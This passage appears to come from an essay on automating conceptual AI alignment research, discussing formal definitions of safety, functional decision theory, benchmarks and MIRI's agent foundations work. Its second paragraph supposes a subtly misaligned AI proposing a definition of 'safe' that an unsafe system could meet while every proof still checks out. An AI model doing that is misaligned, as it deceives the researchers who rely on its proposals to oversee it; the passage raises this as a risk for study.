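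But somebody has to draw up the list, and in some cases nobody knows what belongs on it. An AI system could work out what follows from any graph of logical counterfactuals we give it, but more proofs won't answer Taylor's objection to functional decision theory, which was that nothing makes one graph the right one.

An AI system could also suggest the definitions, but then researchers would have to decide whether to trust its judgement. If it were subtly misaligned, it might propose a definition of "safe" that an unsafe system could satisfy. A proof checker would not catch this, because every theorem about the definition could still be correct. Researchers could look for unsafe systems that satisfy the definition, or have a different AI system look for them, but they would need some independent idea of what they meant by "safe".

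Cotton-Barratt suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research and collecting better training data for it. He thinks that if we could automate this research well, we would be "approximately done" with alignment. He also warns that better conceptual research could contribute to dangerous technologies. The same AI systems can also speed up AI development. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team because its leaders doubted that the work would produce results in time. Faster proofs will answer that doubt only if they speed up the theory more than everything else.
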